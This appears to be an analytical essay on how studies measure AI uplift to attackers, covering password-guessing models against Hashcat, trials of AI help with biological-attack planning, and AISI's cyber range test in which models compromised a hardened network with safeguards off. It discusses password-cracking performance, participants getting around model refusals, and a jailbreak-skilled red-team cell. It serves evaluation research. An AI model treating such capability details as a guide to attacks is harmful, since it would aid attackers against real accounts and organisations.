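MAYA compares methods by number of guesses, but some methods make guesses much faster than others. At the speed Melicher and colleagues estimated in 2016, FLA would need about 19 hours to list 500 million guesses on one graphics card, though newer cards and better code would shorten this considerably. Hashcat could produce and test that many in a fraction of a second against a fast hash. In 19 hours, it could try every rule that MAYA's limit cut off, and then much larger rule sets.

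A recent graphics card needs about 14 hours to test 500 million guesses on a single account protected by bcrypt at a common setting. FLA's slowness in generating guesses would hardly matter there, because it can reuse one list for every account. MAYA's results apply best to passwords protected this way.

For fast hashes, 500 million guesses is a small number. *MoPE* (2025), a paper on combining specialised password guessers, gives 10<sup>12</sup> as typical for offline attacks, 2,000 times as many. At its 2016 speed, FLA would have taken more than four years to generate that many guesses. The ranking at 10<sup>12</sup> guesses could differ in either direction. In the 2015 study, most of the complex passwords that expert rules cracked came after the first billion guesses, so MAYA stops too early to show much of the rules' benefit on similar passwords. But the original FLA paper estimated that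 the network would stay ahead of well-configured conventional tools even at 10<sup>15</sup> guesses.

The lack of expert tuning is the larger gap. The Unicorn rules are a better choice than a small default set, but nobody adapted them to the eight leaks, some of which contain obvious patterns that an expert could exploit. For example, one of the ten most common Taobao passwords is "5201314", which sounds roughly like "I love you forever" in Mandarin, and Corrias and colleagues note that Chinese users often choose numbers for their sound. An analyst who knew this could write rules for it, while FLA learned such habits from the Taobao training data. MAYA shows that FLA can do this well, but how much an attacker gains from it depends on what a skilled person with Hashcat would have found in the same leaks. Another group could add that test using the team's public code.

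## Language models as password guessers: a weak baseline and a weak AI arm

PassGPT, the runner-up among the six networks in MAYA, uses GPT-2's design but was trained only on passwords. Training on ordinary text also exposes a language model to names, words and phrases, which people often use in passwords. Two recent studies of whether this helps reached opposite conclusions. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, trained GPT-2 itself on leaked passwords and reported that it overtook Hashcat. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, tested three small language models without training them on leaked passwords, and simple rules beat them easily.

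Researchers call each side of a comparison an arm. The first study had a weak baseline, which probably made the AI look more useful than it was. The second had a weak AI arm, which made the AI look less useful than it was.

### PassGPT+ against Hashcat

GPT-2 dates from 2019, has 117 million weights and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text. Anand and colleagues trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords of up to ten characters, then counted how many of another 2,381,822 it could guess.

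| Guesses | Hashcat, Best64 | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not given | 22.53% |

Anand and colleagues say their baseline, Hashcat with the Best64 rules, represents "the current state of the art in rule-based password cracking". That is wrong when the number of guesses is large, but Best64 is a reasonable choice at ten million. In the 2015 study by Ur and colleagues, it found more passwords per guess than larger rule sets, which did better only after more guesses.

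The way the team used Hashcat's output may matter more. The team sampled Hashcat's guesses, which can discard the benefit of trying the likeliest ones first, as it did in the PassGAN experiments. PassGPT+ also drew its guesses at random, so both methods lost some of that benefit, and nobody can tell which lost more. The paper doesn't name Hashcat's word list, and the team ran each method only once. The gap was one percentage point at ten million guesses, so a different word list or a better order could have put Hashcat ahead.

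The main result in the abstract is 22.53% at 100 million guesses, but the table has no Hashcat score at that number of guesses. According to the caption, blanks mark values that earlier publications did not report, but the team ran Hashcat itself. The Best64 rules would not necessarily have run out of guesses before 100 million, since they produced about 362 million different ones from a similar word list in the PassGAN experiments.

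To match PassGPT+ at 100 million guesses, Hashcat's score would have needed to rise 4.8-fold from its score at 10 million. It had risen 6.7-fold over the previous tenfold increase in guesses. Such gains slow as the easy passwords run out, and PassGPT+ itself rose only fourfold from 10 million to 100 million guesses. If Hashcat had also risen fourfold, it would have found about 18.5% of the passwords. Hashcat can produce 100 million guesses in seconds, so measuring the real figure would have taken almost no effort.

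The study also left out the statistical tools, which have kept improving. *KAPG* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a Markov model with a list of popular words and found it about as good as FLA on twelve leaks. It trained in about a minute and produced 588,000 guesses a second. Some of the paper's comparisons use estimates for 10<sup>25</sup> guesses, which would take a modern graphics card more than a million years, so they are of little use for judging the first 100 million guesses. The comparisons still make it harder to treat Best64 as the best conventional method.

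### Scores copied from a different test

PassGPT+ appears to beat every earlier neural guesser in the table from a million guesses onward. But the table takes its PassGAN scores, rounded, from the 2019 PassGAN experiments, and its PassGPT scores from *PassGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced that network. Anand and colleagues nonetheless write that they tested all the models on the same held-out set, "ensuring a fair comparison".

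The older test sets contained harder passwords. The PassGAN team split the full leak into training and test sets without first removing duplicates, so nearly every popular password appeared at least once in the training data. Removing the training passwords from the test set then left hardly any popular ones. PassGPT's test set also consisted of rare passwords.

Anand and colleagues started with 11.9 million passwords, the number of distinct RockYou passwords of up to ten characters. They must therefore have split a list without repeats, which put about a fifth of the popular passwords into the test set. By a rough calculation from the published counts, about a fifth of their test passwords belonged to more than one person, compared with a few per cent of PassGAN's. Popular passwords are usually easier to guess, so PassGPT+'s test was easier than PassGAN's.

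The guess counts don't match either. PassGAN's 6.73% at "100 million guesses" comes from 100 million draws that contained only 53 million different strings, while PassGPT+'s guess count includes only unique passwords. Correcting this would not make PassGAN competitive, since it found only 15.1% even with 356 million different guesses.

It could matter for PassGPT, which was much closer. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PagPassGPT*, retrained PassGPT and tested it on RockYou passwords that they had split after removing duplicates, much as in the PassGPT+ study.

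| Guesses | PassGPT, copied scores | PassGPT, rerun by Su and colleagues | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50% | 0.73% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.25% | 5.60% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | 19.37% | 21.43% | 22.53% |

PassGPT+ scores 56%, 33% and 16% higher than the copied figures, but only 7%, 1% and 5% higher than the rerun. The rerun used passwords of up to twelve characters and counted repeated guesses, both of which probably lowered PassGPT's scores. The comparison still uses different test sets, so it can't establish which network is better, but it suggests that much of the 16% gain reported in the abstract came from changing the test.

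Any remaining gain has three possible causes. PassGPT+ started with what GPT-2 had learned from text, was larger than PassGPT, and went through its training data three times instead of once. In their abstract, Anand and colleagues attribute the gain to what GPT-2 had learned, but they acknowledge in their limitations that they did not test the three changes separately.

They also tested PassGPT+ on passwords from a 2020 leak. It found 17.72% of them with 100 million guesses, which is 79% of its RockYou score. They take this as evidence that language knowledge captures lasting habits in how people choose passwords. But they ran no other guesser on the 2020 passwords, so the result measures only absolute capability, and Hashcat might have kept just as large a share of its RockYou score.

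A stronger network, PagPassGPT, was also available. In 2024 it guessed 27.23% of the passwords in its test set within 100 million guesses, or 31.38% with a better method of generating guesses. Su and colleagues compared PagPassGPT only with other neural guessers, as the PassGPT team had done with its own network. A series of such papers can show steady progress from one network to the next without measuring how much any network adds to conventional tools.

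### Ten guesses from an untrained model

Rehman and colleagues studied targeted guessing, in which the attacker knows something about the user. They used Faker, a program that generates personal details, to create 20,000 fictional people. Each language model received a person's name, username, date of birth, location, hobbies, favourite word and email address, and had ten guesses at the password. The table compares the models with the conventional methods.

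| Method | Passwords found within ten guesses |
|---|---|
| PCFG | 31.1% |
| Markov model | 30.4% |
| Joining personal details together | 24.5% |
| Rule-based | 21.9% |
| Keyboard patterns | 17.0% |
| TinyLlama | 1.34% |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 0.64% |
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.57% |

The three models were far smaller than the best open models of October 2025, though the abstract describes them as state-of-the-art. TinyLlama, which scored best, has 1.1 billion weights. None of the three was specially trained on passwords. PassGPT+ has about a tenth as many weights as TinyLlama and competed with Hashcat after such training, so small size alone probably doesn't explain the low scores.

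The models also had little room to answer. Rehman and colleagues limited each reply to between 50 and 80 tokens, which are pieces of text often only a few characters long. This left five to eight tokens for each of the ten numbered guesses, so some replies may have ended before the tenth. Flan-T5-Small scored 0.57% with both one guess and ten, so its last nine guesses added nothing to its score.

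Even the 1.34% for TinyLlama is generous, because it ignores capital letters and symbols. None of the models guessed a single password exactly.

Rehman and colleagues limit their conclusion to models used "out-of-the-box" and expect that training on leaked passwords could improve the results considerably. The paper's subtitle, however, is about why language models in general struggle with password cracking.

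### Where the target passwords came from

Because the people are fictional, the researchers must have produced the target passwords, but the paper doesn't describe how. If a program joined each person's name to their birth year, for example, a rule-based guesser that did the same would score well. A language model might fail on those targets even if its guesses would suit real people.

At least some of the passwords must have contained the personal details that the guessers received, because joining those details together found 24.5% of the passwords in ten guesses. That would be next to impossible if the passwords were random strings.

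Real passwords seem to be harder to guess. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Zou, An and Wang trained language models to guess passwords and tested them on real leaks. Given personal details, their system, PassLLM, guessed the passwords of 12.54 to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 guesses. In the study with fictional people, simple rules scored within that range in only 10 guesses. The two studies used different data, but basic rules are unlikely to be that much more efficient than a specialised system, so the invented passwords were probably unusually regular.

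The fictional-people study also gives two different scores for its rule-based baseline, 21.9% in the table and 33.07% in the discussion. The text lists five conventional methods, only two of which appear in the table. The conclusion names Flan-T5-Small as the best language model, with 0.57%, although TinyLlama scored 1.34%. The rules won by either figure, finding about 16 times as many passwords as TinyLlama at 21.9% and about 25 times as many at 33.07%.

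### Models trained for password guessing

Zou and colleagues better show what language models can do after suitable training. They tested PassLLM on eleven leaked datasets in four situations, and in each they compared it with what the abstract calls its "foremost counterpart".

| What the attacker knows about the user | PassLLM's margin over the strongest rival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | generally 2.87 to 17.07% |
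| Personal details | 15.10 to 45.98% |
| Passwords from other sites | 6.31 to 13.87% |
| Both | 13.44 to 36.14% |

The abstract doesn't name the rivals or specify whether the margins are relative or in percentage points. The largest margin for personal details, 45.98%, must be relative because it exceeds PassLLM's highest success rate, 31.63%. If all the margins in that row are relative, PassLLM led by 1.6 to 10 percentage points. How much of that lead counts as uplift depends on whether the rival was a conventional tool.

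PassLLM's performance depends heavily on how people prompt it. In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026) raised its match rate within 20,000 guesses from 2.02% to 8.48% by changing only the written instruction. They say the original PassLLM paper reported that the wording had "minimal impact".

The 8.48% is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the best instruction using the same test passwords that produced the score. The team also used only one set of RockYou passwords. But the average instruction in that run scored 6.89%, so choosing the best one can't explain most of the improvement. In other runs, some instructions found no passwords at all, so someone who tested the same trained model with a single instruction could have reported anything from 0 to 8.48%.

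These percentages can't be compared with those for PassGPT+, which was tested on 2.4 million distinct passwords. On that test set, 20,000 guesses could score at most 0.84%, so Mazin and colleagues must have used a smaller set or counted repeated passwords. They also ran no conventional tool, so their fourfold improvement shows how much the wording matters but doesn't measure uplift.

### Equal effort on both sides

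Evaluators call the effort spent on getting a system's best performance in a test elicitation. It does for the AI arm what tuning does for the baseline. Suppose each method falls short of the best result that the same attacker could get with it. Then

measured uplift = true uplift + baseline's shortfall − AI's shortfall

In an invented example, an attacker could find 36% of the passwords with AI and 30% with conventional tools, so the true uplift is 6 percentage points. If a poorly configured Hashcat finds only 20%, the measured uplift is 16 points. If Hashcat is well configured but a poorly used AI finds only 10%, the measured uplift is −20 points, and the study will report that AI doesn't help. If Hashcat finds 20% and the AI 26%, the measured uplift is the correct 6 points, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

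Correcting only the baseline would remove the most likely error in the PassGPT+ study but would not improve the study by Rehman and colleagues, where the conventional side was already strong, perhaps unfairly so. Trials of AI misuse can also have a weak AI arm, when participants get poor answers from a model that could have given better ones.

Equal effort has to mean effort that the attacker could make. Someone who can only type questions into a small chat model may do about as badly as TinyLlama did, so the right AI arm for that person is a model that hasn't been trained on passwords. But Anand and colleagues trained PassGPT+ in 30 hours on one consumer graphics card, and many people who could tune Hashcat could do the same. For them, the fair comparison is between a trained model and a tuned Hashcat, which neither study tested.

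## Trials of AI help with biology against an internet-only group

In biology, the non-AI baseline is a group of people who need pay, supervision and sometimes weeks of laboratory time, so a weak baseline is much harder to replace than a badly configured Hashcat run. The main published trials all compare people with a language model and the internet to people with only the internet.

Two trials published in early 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Later trials found large gains on written tasks, but a laboratory trial with 153 novices found no gain in its main result.

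### The usual design

Researchers randomly assign participants to a control group with internet access alone or a second group with internet access plus an AI model. Both groups attempt the same tasks within the same time limit. Specialists then grade the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other, at least when the groups are large.

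The AI group can also use the internet, so the difference between the groups is a combined gain, from using AI with the internet rather than the internet alone. This gain equals marginal uplift only if searching the internet is the best non-AI method available to these people.

Because researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, they grade written plans and answers or assign safer laboratory work that requires some of the same skills.

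Few companies publish such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, presumably because it counted only tests of recent models.

### The trials of early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 had only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

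On a 10-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than the experts without it. For the students, the difference was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. Access to GPT-4 did not make participants faster.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large would arise by chance if the model had no effect. A team that makes many comparisons will probably get a low p-value somewhere by luck, and OpenAI had several measures for each task and each kind of participant. It therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of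 comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, a p-value would have to be below 0.1%. OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the team had tested nothing else.

The experts may have gained more than the students because OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of those refusals.

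RAND had published its own trial a few days earlier. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised researchers into twelve teams of three, called red cells, to play attackers. In each of four scenarios, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models, which the report does not name. The cells had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

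Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for whether its biology was feasible and whether the operation was. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One cell scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37, below the ordinary average of 2.88.

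The internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the cells with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). The cells with one model did slightly better than the internet-only cells, and the cells with the other did somewhat worse. The graders judged none of the twelve plans satisfactory.

The control group had only four teams, so one unusual team could change the result. The lowest-scoring of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario. Without that team, the control average would have been 3.70.

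Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. They had added three cells, all with a model. Two were made up of people with little experience of biology or AI, and their plans scored worst and third-worst of all 15. The third cell's members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards but had no experience in biology or operations, and their plan scored highest, at 5.24. Fewer graders scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. According to the researchers, this cell did well on the biology mainly because its members had read the published research carefully, not because of the model. If so, the internet contained material for a much better plan than most of the internet-only cells wrote.

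### Larger gains on written tasks

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a larger difference in its system card (a report on safety tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI groups used versions of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
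|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under the same grading scheme. Opus 4 raised scores by 38 percentage points, which is a large gain even for groups this small. But every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a score of 63% did not mean the plan would have worked.

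The control group's result also limits how high the ratio can go. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. Anthropic had named a ratio of 5 or a difference of 80 points as a sign of significant additional risk, so this trial could not have reached either threshold. Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out serious help to novices, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

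In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate research and misuse. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on longer tasks, most on one task each. The AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

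Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. On one test, of practical virology questions, the scores were 5.1% and 27.7%. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the paper's confidence interval for this figure is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI.

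The team had scores for experts working without AI on four tests, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI, rather than being assigned at random, which allowed each person to be compared with themselves. They were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to use AI when they shouldn't. It also gave them little reason to keep searching on hard questions, which could have lowered the scores without AI more than the scores with it.

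In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a trial with more skilled participants. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published laboratory procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have made the whole procedure fail.

| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
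|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of an internet-only control group of six people, but the card's text does not give that group's average. Participants with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who had used its predecessor. This could be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, or to the schedule, since the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

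The same card describes a second exercise as an uplift trial, although it mentions no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophe, and expert graders judged both the plans and how much the model had contributed. They found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Without a control group, the quality of the plans measures absolute capability, and the graders' view of the model's contribution depends on their estimate of what the biologists would have written without it.

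### From written answers to laboratory work

Language models now score so well on most public multiple-choice tests of relevant biology that the tests barely distinguish between them, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*. Those scores don't show whether a person with a model could do the physical work. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words.

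Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot the company ran in 2024, in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. A model has little room to improve on a control group that succeeds at nearly everything.

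A much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed in the summer of 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for a more dangerous procedure. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

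| Result | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the core task with the highest success rate | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same task, among regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the team had chosen before the trial began. So few people finished the sequence that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet-only group. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both sets of figures were too high for the internet-only group and much too high for the AI group.

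Other measures favoured AI. Participants with AI finished the task in the second row about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis designed after the results were in, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

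The computer-based study and the laboratory study both gave novices models from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on the computer-based problems more than tripled, but completion of the laboratory sequence did not improve. Errors in the models' advice explain part of this difference. For one task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group but got them right no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment in a way that text can't.

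Written scores can also misrepresent what participants know or can do. OpenAI noted that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and that people using the internet don't always record every detail they find. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore have come from how much people wrote rather than how much they knew. According to Anthropic, even writing a perfect protocol in the Mythos Preview trial would have been far from carrying out the procedure, because it is hard for experts too.

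The written results still have some value despite the poor laboratory results. Someone who can't write a workable plan will probably fail in the laboratory too, so help with planning may matter for people who already have practical skills. Hands-on work also wasn't always the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues had expected the task in the second row to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the novices without AI completed it.

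### What the control groups could use

An "internet-only" group can have quite different resources from one trial to the next.

| Trial | What the control group could use | Preparation for using AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet and prior knowledge, but no AI, including AI search | Training for everyone, with time to practise |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Internet in English, without printed sources or the dark web | Two-page guide |
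| Anthropic, 2025 | "Basic internet resources" | No specific guidance on using the tools |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Internet, including videos and online textbooks, with AI blocked | Four hours of training for everyone |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Internet, using a search page without AI answers | Some participants had tested models before |

Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their results, so a control group with ordinary internet access may use AI without meaning to. This makes the measured uplift too small. Suppose 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, its success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift is 15 percentage points instead of 20.

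The trials varied in how strictly they kept the control group from using AI. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in the control group who used generative AI, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools and AI search answers on participants' devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to occasional AI use in a survey at the end, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to choose Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI answers, and could not rule out that people used other models elsewhere. Anthropic didn't specify in its description of the 2025 trial whether the control group's search results included AI answers.

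Blocking AI answers also makes the control group less like people using the internet today. As with the AI-assisted cracking tools, excluding AI from the baseline measures what AI of any kind adds, while including it measures only what one model adds to the AI people already have. The first measure is more useful for tracking how risk has changed since chatbots appeared, and Anthropic approximates it by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

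Internet access is also a weaker baseline than the best non-AI means. None of these control groups could take a laboratory course or ask an expert for advice. Hong and colleagues barred participants in both groups from studying the tasks outside the sessions, and blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. These rules were sensible for an experiment, but a determined novice with eight weeks could enrol in a course, and someone with a knowledgeable friend could ask for help. A lone attacker who wants to avoid attention might do neither, so whether the trials understate the baseline depends on whom they are meant to represent.

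For a long virology task in the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that contained the key method. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. This was the only one of the eight problem sets on which AI did not help. The team thinks that having the paper meant participants needed to read rather than search, which suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other sets came from finding the right information. The evidence is weak, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, a good reading list or a librarian might have helped the control group close some of the gap on other tasks.

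### How well participants used the models

The AI side of a comparison can also fall short, as it did in the study of small language models guessing passwords. On several tests in the computer-based study, models alone outscored the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone and assisted novices scored 25.3%, so copying that model's answers would have nearly doubled the novices' score. In the Mythos Preview trial, the model did about as well alone as with a biologist.

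In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although the work involved judging things by eye. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. More practice might have improved the results, but Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did no better on the only task with enough successes to check. This comparison is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

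Refusals weakened the AI side in the earliest trials. One of the two models in the RAND study refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells using it went back to ordinary searching. Testing a model that refuses is a realistic way to measure how much the public version helps, but it understates what the model could do for an attacker who had removed its safeguards, which is why Anthropic tested versions without them.

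### Reassurance or too little evidence

Some readers took the 2024 results as good news. DailyAI, a news site, found it "comforting" that no RAND team had produced a workable plan. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs…*, shared the study as a negative result that deserved more attention, though it warned that the outcome was sensitive to who was on each team. Mouton and colleagues reported no significant difference, but they also drew the stronger conclusion that the models of 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

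There is a reasonable case for this view. Mouton and colleagues found that the models' worrying answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information participants could find without AI, and pointed out that biological terrorism is still rare. Obstacles such as laboratory access and skills may therefore matter more than information. If so, even a real improvement in written answers would add little to the danger.

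Critics reply that the studies were too small to support such a conclusion. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI result was conclusive, and that they were mainly useful for showing how to design better studies. A rough calculation from RAND's published figures supports this, because the data are compatible with the models having lowered viability by about 1.2 points or raised it by about 0.8, and a rise of that size would have been worth knowing about. OpenAI also questioned whether the usual significance test suits this kind of research, since the test is designed to avoid false alarms and missing a real danger could do far more harm.

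When Anthropic published its positive results in 2025, it called them an important update to the RAND finding because models had improved substantially since RAND's trial. That is probably true, but Anthropic also used different participants, tasks and graders, and removed the safeguards. Comparing the two trials therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from better models.

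The laboratory trial is the strongest evidence for those who doubt that AI has helped novices much. It was large by the standards of this research, it tested practical lab work rather than written answers, and its pooled estimate makes an improvement of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely. But only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

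In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, but it applied strong safeguards without waiting for trials to settle the question. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by September 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give such help. Its assessments had therefore shifted towards whether models could speed up experts' work or replace them. The post urged Anthropic to run larger trials with human participants.

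## Tests of AI in cyberattacks: scores without a non-AI arm

Most of the biology trials had a control group, but the best-known tests in computer security don't, because they measure how AI models perform alone. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI did not report how a team of people or conventional attack software would do on the same network.

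Strong evidence now shows that models can complete attacks by themselves. Researchers know much less about how much models help human attackers, and the evidence on whether real attacks have changed comes mainly from what government agencies observe. Each question needs its own evidence, because a model could do well alone but add little to a skilled criminal's work, or make ordinary crime much cheaper without impressive test results.

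### The Zero Energy result

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. In earlier ones, the designers deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy, the network described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no such route. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

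The models had to gain administrative control of the computers in the research division. They started with a network connection but no login details, and AISI told them only the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
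| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The test network took five months to build, as *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out. Some news coverage compared the two times as if the model had outpaced people, but the comparison involves no human attackers.

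Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions of the models will do. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which could have made the task easier or harder, because a small network has fewer ways in but is simpler to explore.

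These conditions limit what the result can show about a real company. They would matter less when measuring uplift, because people attacking the same network without AI would have had the same advantages. If the mistake made Zero Energy easy enough for any competent team, a team without AI would also have succeeded more often, and the difference in success rates would have been small. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the mistake contributed to the result.

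The perfect record also comes from a single network, Zero Energy. A model with a true success rate of 78% would win all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra clearly succeeds on this network most of the time. The runs give little information about how often it would succeed on other networks.

AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level of the company's cyber risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This is a threshold of absolute capability, and Zero Energy is a suitable test for it. A model could meet it even if a hired team could do the same work for less money.

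### Turning a perfect score into uplift

When the success rate with AI is 100%, the marginal uplift depends on the success rate without AI, which is missing. The uplift could be anywhere from zero, if professional attackers with the same time and money would always get in without AI, to 100 percentage points, if they never would.

A paid human team would make the most informative baseline. AISI could hire penetration testers, give them the same goal and starting point and their usual software but no AI, and record how often they succeeded, how long they took and what they charged. This would be expensive, and a team that had succeeded once would already know the network on any later attempt. Even one team would help, though, since a single firm's results in the 2015 password study were enough to show how badly default settings understated what professionals could do. A human result would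 also give AISI a measure of difficulty that it lacks. The institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, a weakly defended range it used in April, but can't quantify the difference.

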